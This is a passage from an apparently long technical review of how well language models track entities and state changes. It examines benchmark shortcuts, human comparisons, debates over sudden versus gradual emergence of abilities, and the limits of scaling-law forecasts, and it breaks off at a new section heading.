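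Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The models were therefore not relying on knowledge of where people usually keep keys or letters.

### Cues in the published examples

Drożdż and Heilbron's published examples contain other cues. In the easiest choice, Dora puts a photo into a bag. In the right continuation she later takes it from the bag, and in the wrong one she takes it from a drawer. The story has not mentioned a drawer, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring places already mentioned. In four of the 11 published pairs, the wrong continuation names a place new to the story, although in three of those four the right continuation also names that place, as the object's next destination.

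A larger problem is that only two of the 11 wrong continuations test whether a model tracks changes. Those two take the object from a place where it used to be. In the other nine, the object has never been in the place named, so a model can reject them if it tracks which places the story has linked to the object. A model that uses only those links, and not the order of events, would get those nine right and could guess at the other two. If the published pairs are typical, it would score about 91 percent, slightly more than Pythia's best result.

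The answer test also has a shortcut, because in every published example the right answer is the last place named in the last sentence that names the object. The attention heads in GPT-2 XL were using the same information. The result for small models is therefore good evidence that they can link an object to a place in ordinary prose, but much weaker evidence that they can follow a series of changes.

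A better test would move an object without naming it. If Dora puts a key in a box and then empties the box into a drawer, the last sentence that names the key gives its old location. Kim and Schuster tried something similar with instructions to move everything in one box to another. GPT-3.5 did better than guessing after a few changes, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of changes grew. Even after T5-base was trained on such instructions, nearly all its mistakes were on cases that included them.

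### How fair the human comparison is

The human scores come from 48 native English speakers recruited online. They had 40 seconds to read a story and then 15 seconds to read the question and respond. The published stories at the fourth level have about 55 words, so 40 seconds is enough to read one more than once. Having to answer from memory put people at a bigger disadvantage than the time limit did, because a model can refer back to every word of the story as it answers.

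Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. They expected few people to remember the contents of seven boxes, but had no trouble with the task themselves when they could look back. They did not test this formally.

Inattention probably lowered the human scores too. Even at the easiest level, where one object goes into one place, people were wrong 11 to 13 percent of the time, and it is hard to believe that adults can't track objects better than that.

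Other choices favoured the human participants. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50 percent on a task, which removed five participants from the choice test and seven from the answer test. Those excluded got at most eight of a test's 18 questions right, so including them would lower the human average on the choice test from 79.3 percent to 76 percent or less. The models also faced harder stories on average. Nearly two thirds of their stories came from the fourth and fifth levels, the two hardest, while people saw none from the fifth and only a third of their stories came from the fourth.

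The best models probably beat people at remembering where things are after one timed reading of a short story. It is much less certain that a model with 410 million parameters tracks entities as well as a person, because of the cues in the choice test.

### Why the reported size fell

The clearest reason is that choosing an answer is easier than producing one. OLMo 2 shows this best because Drożdż and Heilbron used the same kinds of stories for both tests. With 1 billion parameters, the base model scored 88.5 percent on the choice test, well above the human average, but the instruction-tuned version scored only 55.3 percent when it had to name the place. On that second test, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 percent, and only the 32-billion-parameter model, at 93.5 percent, did better than people. For OLMo 2, "human level" therefore begins at 1 billion parameters or below when the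 model chooses an answer, and between 13 billion and 32 billion when it has to name the place.

The 32-billion-parameter model is also the exception to the trend on the choice test, where its base version did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect a change in how its developers trained it, and left it out of their fitted curve. They may be right, but leaving it out reduces the OLMo 2 fit to three sizes, and they excluded it after seeing the result. After instruction tuning, the model did extremely well on the answer test, which suggests that a low score on the choice test doesn't always mean poor tracking. The choice score depends on the probability of a whole sentence, including where the object goes next, and many things besides tracking affect that probability. Instruction tuning lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's choice score by more than 10 points,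 even though it made OLMo 2 models far better at answering questions.

The boxes test also requires more of a model. To say where an object is, a model has to name only one place, which is usually given in the last mention of the object. To say what a box contains, it has to list every object that went in and leave out those that came out. If a model is right about each of three objects 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole box right only 51 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues found that models are also unreliable at tracking removals from a box, and the stories never require a list of what remains.

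Natural wording may help small models, but none of the four studies changed only the wording. The best evidence comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which presents the same sequences of changes in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. On the easiest sequences, small models were almost perfect in a format borrowed from an existing test of long texts but close to chance with spreadsheet cells. The format alone can therefore determine whether a small model appears able to track changes.

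Code training explains less of the gap than it first seemed to. Pythia 410M trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, mostly ordinary language, which is fewer than the tokens of extra code that Kim and colleagues found helpful. But the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 includes some code, so their results don't show that a model could learn to track entities without any. To find out, researchers would have to train matching models with and without code and run both kinds of test on each.

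The studies also set different standards for success. Kim and Schuster tested whether a model could do better than guessing on boxes that had changed, while Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether it could match the average person. Anyone naming a single model size at which entity tracking begins would have to specify the task, the answer format and the required score.

### Harder and longer tasks

Models begin to track harder kinds of change only at sizes above those of the open models tested in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which had 275 million to 7 billion parameters. The models chose between five possible final states. When new values replaced old ones, the models with 7 billion parameters were right about 90 percent of the time. When variables could also swap values, every model scored at chance at every length, even though the researchers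 counted only each model's best result across the six formats.

Leading models tested for the same paper, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also fall to chance accuracy on swaps, but only in long texts. Such changes matter in practice. In many of the short Python programs the researchers sampled, as in the test's harder sequences, a change at almost any step could alter the final result.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding task. It gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of up to 64 events, such as moving objects until they hit an obstacle or reflecting part of the grid. The models had to write out the entire final grid. They could reason at length first but could not use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got the grid exactly right 95 percent of the time after one event and 13 percent of the time after 64.

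Accumulating small errors would produce roughly this decline. If each event had an independent 5 percent chance of spoiling the grid, only about 4 percent of grids would still be correct after 64 events. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better than that. The scoring is also strict. A model that got each of 250 cells right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect grid only 8 percent of the time.

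On the longer lists, which had 8 to 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 41 percent of grids exactly right, Claude 5 Sonnet 26 percent, and the other four models between 3 and 7 percent. One of those four was Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, so large size doesn't guarantee success. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 got similar shares of grids exactly right, but when both got the same grid wrong, Kimi K2.5 typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax M2.5 had 67.

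*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) followed ChatGPT through step-by-step instructions and found two kinds of mistake that became much more common as the steps went on. The model kept earlier errors, and it changed things that the current step did not affect. Sometimes an unprompted change happened to correct an earlier error, so a correct final answer does not prove that the model tracked every step.

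Performance declines similarly over long practical tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on data analysis in which later requests build on earlier results. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. The agents were better at setting up an analysis than at revising it or returning to an earlier version.

People are still far better than models at tracking changes in video. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026), people averaged 90.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44 percent, only modestly better than guessing from how common each answer was. More reasoning did not help Gemini. A model has to recognise what is happening in a video before it can track anything, so part of this gap may come from poor perception. *NarrativeTrack* (Ha, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were no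 better at following people across scenes. Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters scored 57 percent and Video-LLaMA2 with 72 billion scored 50 percent, though these two models also differ in design and training.

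## Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually

Researchers who disagree about the size at which models begin to track entities assume that there is such a size. If the ability grows gradually, the size at which it seems to begin depends on the score a researcher requires. If it appears suddenly, tests on smaller models may give no warning of it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness as contested.

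### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay at chance up to some size and then rise well above it, so extending the curve from small models would not have predicted the rise. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the 175-billion-parameter version scored at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

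Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by the shape of their curves. Among tasks involving entities, scores rose smoothly on questions from Wikidata, reasoning about coloured objects and following the state of a chess game, but no model did better than chance at tracking shuffled objects. That task was therefore not emergent in 2022, but they listed it as a candidate for future emergence.

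### Shuffled objects

In this task, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, several people each start with a different object and then swap objects in pairs. There are as many swaps as people. The model has to name the object one person holds at the end.

*Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives PaLM's scores at three sizes, both when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

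| Objects | Chance | Written reasoning | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | No | 32.0% | 30.4% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 33% | Yes | 31.6% | 36.4% | 58.8% |
| 5 | 20% | No | 20.4% | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 20% | Yes | 19.6% | 18.8% | 57.6% |
| 7 | 14% | No | 12.8% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 14% | Yes | 10.8% | 13.6% | 42.4% |

Each version has 250 questions, which gives a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so every score without written reasoning is consistent with guessing. Written reasoning made no clear difference to the two smaller models but raised the largest model's score far above chance. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps only above a certain model size, and written reasoning meets that definition here. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that written reasoning helps most when the model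 is large, the task takes several steps and the scaling curve is otherwise flat, as is the case for the largest model on shuffled objects.

The curve for the same task is therefore steep if the model may write before answering and flat if it may not. A lack of layers is unlikely to explain the flat curve, since Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needs only 17 layers for seven updates.

It is also unclear how sudden the rise was, because the largest PaLM is almost nine times the size of the next one, and a gradual rise between them would produce the same three scores. Factors other than size also affected performance. With written reasoning, the original GPT-3 got 18 percent of the five-object questions right, while code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained on code, got 90 percent.

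*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that the older tests typically need only a few steps of reasoning, because their designers wanted to challenge the models of the time.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. They suppose that a model's loss per token on a task falls smoothly with size:

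loss per token = (c / N)^a

where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is L × (1 − e^(−loss)), which gives credit for partial progress.

The same arithmetic applies to entities. Suppose a text contains ten bindings, and a test counts an answer as correct only if the model recalls all ten. If it recalls each with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it recalls all ten 35 percent of the time (0.90^10). If the probability for each is 0.99, it recalls all ten 90 percent of the time.

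| Probability of recalling each binding | Average number recalled | All ten, if errors are independent | All ten, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% | 0 to 50% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 0 to 80% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 0 to 90% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 50 to 95% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 90 to 99% |

The last column matters because, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, errors are not independent. At 0.90, joint recall is highest if all the errors fall in the same 10 percent of texts, since the model then recalls everything in the other 90 percent. It is lowest if every text contains exactly one error, since the model then never recalls all ten items. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 could therefore raise the joint score by anything from 0 to 99 points. A model that confuses two neighbouring clauses probably gets both wrong, so actual scores are likely to be somewhat above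 the figures that assume independence.

A small test can also make a weak ability look absent. If a model recalls each binding with probability 0.50 and its errors are independent, it would recall all ten in about one of every 1,000 texts. It would most likely score zero on a test of 250 texts.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped when they counted only perfect answers, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many edits each would need to be correct. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

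"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92 percent of the abilities Wei's team had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's most probable option is the right one. For LaMDA, another family of Google models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Choosing a suitable metric also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

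The arithmetic results are strong evidence because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence because its meaning depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scoring rules.

### What scoring leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already looked at scoring, with mixed results. On six emergent tasks, loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed at chance, which supports Schaeffer's argument. But on three tasks where models had to write an answer, loss also began to fall faster at about the size where accuracy rose. Scores that gave partial credit jumped as well, although some, such as ROUGE, are not linear either.

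On three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together in smaller models and separated only at a certain size. Some of the smooth improvement in loss therefore did not reflect a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence.

Schaeffer's formula limits how much scoring can explain. Requiring L correct tokens instead of one multiplies the loss by L, which affects accuracy as much as making the model L^(1/a) times smaller. This moves the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of size to the right but does not make it steeper. If a is 0.34, the exponent of Hoffmann's size penalty, a model must be about 870 times larger to get ten tokens right as often as the smaller model gets one right. Whether the task requires one token or ten, going from 10 to 90 percent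 accuracy takes a model about 8,700 times larger. For a tenfold increase in size to be enough, a would have to be about 1.3.

All-or-nothing scoring can therefore hide early progress, but a steep rise in the score still requires loss on the task to fall much faster than average loss usually does.

PaLM's results with written reasoning illustrate this. Suppose the model handles each swap correctly with a fixed probability, and guesses if it makes a mistake. The largest PaLM's scores then imply similar probabilities per swap, 0.86 with five objects and 0.85 with seven. The 62-billion-parameter model scored so low with five objects that its loss per swap must have been at least roughly four times the largest model's, but Hoffmann's size penalty only halves between those two sizes. The fixed-probability assumption also fails with three objects, where it predicts 76 percent and PaLM scored 59,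 so compounding errors are at most part of the explanation.

### Loss and size

Some of the apparent suddenness may come from measuring scale by parameter count. Wei and colleagues also plotted the scores of the Gopher and Chinchilla model families on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, against how well each model predicted Wikipedia text. In both families, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing and the largest model did far better, but the largest Gopher model has 280 billion parameters and the largest Chinchilla model has only 70 billion. These results fit either a different parameter threshold for each family or a shared one between 7 billion and 70 billion.

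Ranking these models by predicted loss gives a more sensible order. The table shows the losses that the original Hoffmann formula predicts from the sizes and token counts that Wei and colleagues list.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 2.15 | About chance |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 2.12 | About chance |
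| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.99 | Well above chance |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,340 billion | 1.94 | Well above chance |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks and has the lower predicted loss, which fits the idea that ability follows loss more closely than it follows model size. This does not show that loss is the cause, because the two largest models used almost the same amount of computation, and loss and computation were closely related in both families. Four models are also too few to locate a threshold.

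Models with similar average loss can differ in what they can do. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. The Hoffmann formula predicts losses of 1.97 for PaLM, 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.96 for LaMDA, so predicted loss does not explain why PaLM did better than LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more multilingual text and code. Differences in training data also make it hard to compare loss across model families, because a model's loss on any text depends partly on how much similar text it has seen.

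### The quantization model

Total loss can fall smoothly even when particular abilities change suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model learns in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact about one person or a method for continuing a sequence of numbers. A model has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

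Let p_k be the share of predictions that need unit k, where k is the unit's rank by frequency. The model assumes that

p_k = k^−(α + 1) / ζ

where α is a positive constant and ζ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs only one unit, and that learning the unit lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. Here a is a loss, not the exponent in Schaeffer's formula. A model that has learned the first n units then has an average loss of

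L = a + (b − a) × (sum of p_k for all k above n)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ)

The excess loss above a falls as a power law in n, the number of units learned. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the excess loss also follows a power law in N, with exponent α. If α is 0.4, going from 1,000 units to 10,000 cuts the excess loss by 60 percent. The model learns each of the 9,000 new abilities suddenly, but none accounts for more than a tiny part of the drop.

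Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each unit. The rarest unit it can learn from D training examples then has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α + 1)), so the data exponent is α / (α + 1). Zhao and Ren's feature model gives the same exponent if a feature's importance is proportional to its frequency.

This relationship can be checked against the published laws.

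| Law | Size exponent | Data exponent predicted from it | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann, corrected | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

The prediction is too low every time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly found that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the exponents for size and steps are equal.

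Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on data built to satisfy their assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Total loss followed a smooth power law, while the networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language models learn this way.

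The evidence from language models is more mixed. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, while on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens take several units to predict, but they concede that a smooth process with no units might be a simpler explanation.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to count how often Pythia uses each unit. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters would change most if the model trained on them, since tokens that depend on the same unit should affect the same parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing numbered lists. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of −1.24, while the measured scaling law implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this test could not have distinguished their model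 from many others.

For stored knowledge, the model fits the sudden jump that Gu and colleagues found with equally frequent biographies.

### The percolation model

The units in the quantization model are independent of one another. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps in ability to separate pieces of knowledge becoming connected.

Researchers trained a small GPT-style model on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any property of a class is valid for any entity in it, but the training data links each entity to only 15 percent of its class's properties. The data might include "a man walks" and "a lawyer is stoic" but not "a lawyer walks." To classify that last sentence as valid, the model has to learn that men and lawyers belong to the same class.

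Percolation theory, which physicists use to study when scattered connections join up into a large network, suggests when this becomes possible. Draw a dot for each entity and each property, and a line between an entity and a property whenever they have appeared together. At first the lines form many small clusters. Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible line is present with probability p. An entity then has lines to about p × K properties, and each of those has lines to about p × E entities. A cluster can keep growing once each entity leads to more than one other, which happens when

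p² × E × K > 1, or p > 1 / √(E × K)

The threshold comes after about √(E × K) of the E × K possible lines have appeared. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 pairs. Beyond this point, most entities and properties in a class soon belong to one large cluster, and the model can in principle infer pairs it has never seen.

The training curves had three phases. The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, going from almost no correct answers to almost all. Learning which descriptions fit which entities took longer. Accuracy stayed slightly above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes, then climbed steadily to 30 to 35 percent. Memorising the pairs in the training data could have produced only about 15 to 20 percent, so the model was generalising to new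 pairs.

Lubana and colleagues tested the threshold by varying the number of descriptive properties, K, while keeping the number of entities fixed. Their formula predicts that performance starts to climb after an amount of training proportional to √K, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. When they rescaled the curves by √K, the starting points for matching descriptions to entities lined up. The time needed to learn grammar did not change, as they had expected.

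The prediction did not hold for a related task, in which the model had to put scrambled sentences back in order. The model began to do this for descriptive sentences after an amount of training proportional to K^1.5, so four times as many properties took eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues leave this unexplained, but suggest that the model needs extra time to learn how to use its knowledge of classes for this task.

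The test supports the square-root relationship for properties but not for entities, because it did not vary the number of entities. It also varied the amount of training rather than the size of the model, so it does not show how many parameters a jump would require. The theory describes a sudden start followed by gradual growth, which is a change of slope rather than a leap from failure to success. Still, the changes were not just a product of scoring. Lubana and colleagues tracked several measures, and loss also dropped at the boundaries between phases.

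### Runs that differ only in random seed

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. A random seed determines each model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and a different seed can produce a model with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

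At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well and others mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Plotting one run per size produced a sudden rise with some seeds. In a similar counting task, other seeds gave an almost straight line.

Suppose, for example, that successful training runs score 90 percent and failed ones 0, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 72 percent, but anyone who trained one model of each size would see only scores of 0 or 90 percent. In 39 percent of such experiments, at least one model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. This could explain Pythia's irregular binding scores, where the 12-billion-parameter model did worse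 than the one with 2.8 billion, though nobody can tell from single runs.

There was also a real threshold, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. No single-layer model could handle longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one series and at a width of two attention heads in another. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task.

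The runs still fell into two groups when scored by a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, instead of by accuracy. This is the best evidence that scoring does not explain every jump. The average across runs can be smooth even when each run either learned the method or did not.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 10 percent of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above the chance level of 25 percent. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance. The split remained when they measured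 loss.

Much of this difference came from the answer format, because the models that scored near zero had not learned to answer with one of the options. The models also shared most of their starting weights, so full training runs may differ from one another more or less than these models did.

Two earlier results on entities are consistent with this. Only some of Ravulapalli and Chadha's small transformers learned the binding task, and the order of the training examples could determine how models tracked rearranged objects.

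### Observations that separate the accounts

These accounts make different predictions about what researchers would see if they measured an ability more carefully.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Probabilities of correct answers improve smoothly with size | Jumps that remain under a continuous score with plenty of test questions |
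| Loss threshold | Models with equal loss have equal ability, whatever their size | Models with equal loss on the same text but very different ability |
| Quantization | Single facts or skills appear suddenly, in order of frequency | Gradual improvement on single facts in repeated runs, or an order unrelated to frequency |
| Percolation | Generalisation to unseen pairs begins at a point that grows as √(E × K) | A starting point that does not move when the number of entities or properties changes |
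| Variation between seeds | Near a jump, repeated runs form two groups whose proportions change gradually with size | Runs of the same size that all score about the same |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model might learn each unit suddenly, at a size that varies with the random seed, while a strict scoring rule gives no credit for the first few units. The evidence is strongest for hidden progress, which researchers have found by rescoring the same answers, and for variation between seeds in small models. The evidence for discrete units in large language models is much weaker, because predictions for most tokens improve gradually and researchers cannot tell a jump from noise in a single run.

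The two best-supported accounts imply different results for a single training run near a jump. If scoring fully explains the jump, a model that recalls all ten bindings 35 percent of the time should recall each one about 90 percent of the time, assuming independent errors, and repeated runs should give similar results. If runs fall into two groups, 35 percent could instead be the average of some models that nearly always recall all ten and others that almost never do. Distinguishing these cases requires a score for each binding and several runs at each model size, but published scaling curves for entities rarely include both.

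## What the curves can and cannot forecast

Suppose a company plans a model ten times larger than its last one and wants to know whether it could run a shop's order desk, keeping 200 customers' orders separate as the customers change them. A forecaster can't answer this from a single curve. They have to estimate the loss that the planned computation will achieve, what that loss implies for an entity measure such as binding capacity, what the model would then score on a test of handling orders, and how well a model with that score would do the job. Past forecasts have been reliable only for the first step, from computation to loss.

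### From computation to loss

The best recent test of that step comes from Delphi, a series of models that the open-model project Marin trained to study scaling. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page for one of these models, a forecast recorded in advance came within 0.2 percent of the largest model's final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, which took about 10^23 arithmetic operations, 300 times as many as the forecast used.

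The Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of about 2 nats for such a model, so the error was roughly 0.004 nats. That is much smaller than the usual difference in loss between runs with different random starting points, so Marin's accuracy may have been partly luck.

A forecast like this assumes that the large run will have enough training text, and it may not. The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* projects that a leading model in 2031 will use 11 times as much pretraining computation as one in 2028, but that its shortfall of training text will grow from a factor of 4 to a factor of 15. Developers can repeat the text they have, but for stored knowledge this only adds exposures to the same facts, so a larger model might have spare capacity and few new facts to fill it.

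An excellent forecast of a model's loss does not guarantee a good forecast of its abilities. The largest Delphi model solved 25.9 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a logistic curve fitted to the smaller Delphi models' scores predicted about 14 percent, even though some of those models had used a tenth as much computation as the largest.

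### From loss to entity measures and test scores

No published formula converts loss into a number of facts, bindings or updates. Most entity laws avoid this problem by predicting from parameter count instead of loss, but they must then assume a fixed training recipe, which a developer might easily change. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu et al.) found a trade-off between language and coding tasks when code made up 15 to 25 percent of the training data. Code probably also helps entity tracking, so changing its share could shift a tracking curve at every model size.

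*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often loss predicts test scores in general, sorting the curves from an earlier study of 46 tasks by shape. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

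The 39 percent applies to one set of models, and a task that looks flat in that set might improve in larger ones. Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task can produce different curves in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in a study of models with similar losses, but a trend appeared when the losses covered a wider range.

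Forecasts also depend on the validation text, which is the text used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two text collections followed the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared much better than the other. On a question-answering test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. Forecasters therefore have to choose the validation text in advance and keep it fixed.

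Average loss is an imperfect guide to task performance, partly because averaging discards information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the lost information with NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts a language model's later test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 separate tokens.

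Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. On 66 tasks, its predictions for new runs were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves had the big advantage of being given the true later loss. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also good, as its 80 percent intervals contained 78 percent of the results.

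However, NeuNeu uses the first 20 percent of a training run to forecast the rest, and does not predict what a larger model will do before training starts. Much of its advantage also comes from the model's own early scores, since a version with no information about loss still beat the logistic curves on nine of ten benchmarks. On all ten, the full version did better than one that received only average probabilities, which supports the idea that averages discard useful information. The obvious next step for entities would be to give such a forecaster the probabilities of tokens that name people, places and objects.

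### Forecasts from benchmarks and release dates

Another approach predicts a difficult test from easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They found that three underlying capabilities accounted for about 97 percent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 percent. Their law has two parts:

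capability = family's efficiency × log(computation) + family's starting level

test score = logistic function of a weighted sum of the capabilities

Model families can differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of computation, but models with the same capabilities should get the same test score. This lets researchers fit one curve to many families instead of relying on the three to five models in a typical family.

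Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then tested it on 30 larger ones. For arithmetic tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the smaller models were already nearly perfect. The law predicted scores well on four tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, and much better than computation alone did. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that acts over many steps) from weaker models' scores. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues recorded predictions for models that did not yet exist. Their predictions for the emergent tasks matched the scores of the 20 new models available by September, including Llama 3.1 405B, well.

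This is a strong record, but it covers an easier problem than the company's. Some of the models used for the fit already scored slightly above chance on the emergent tasks, so the rise had begun. A forecaster can't benchmark a planned model, so applying the law to one also requires smaller models from the same family. None of the eight benchmarks directly tests whether a model can track changing entities.

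In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. Each method starts from either training computation or release date. Some predict the test score directly, and others first predict a general measure of capability. That measure is either the first of Ruan's capabilities or an Elo rating, which is based on how often people prefer a model's answers to other models' answers. The table shows the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

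| Intermediate measure | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First capability from benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicts well because it reflects better training methods as well as more computation. But errors of 8 points or more are large when some test periods lasted only two months.

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how AI agents would perform on three benchmarks. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they forecast that models would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of nearly eight years reasonably reflects how little data they had, but it is too wide to help a company decide what to build next year.

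### From a test score to use

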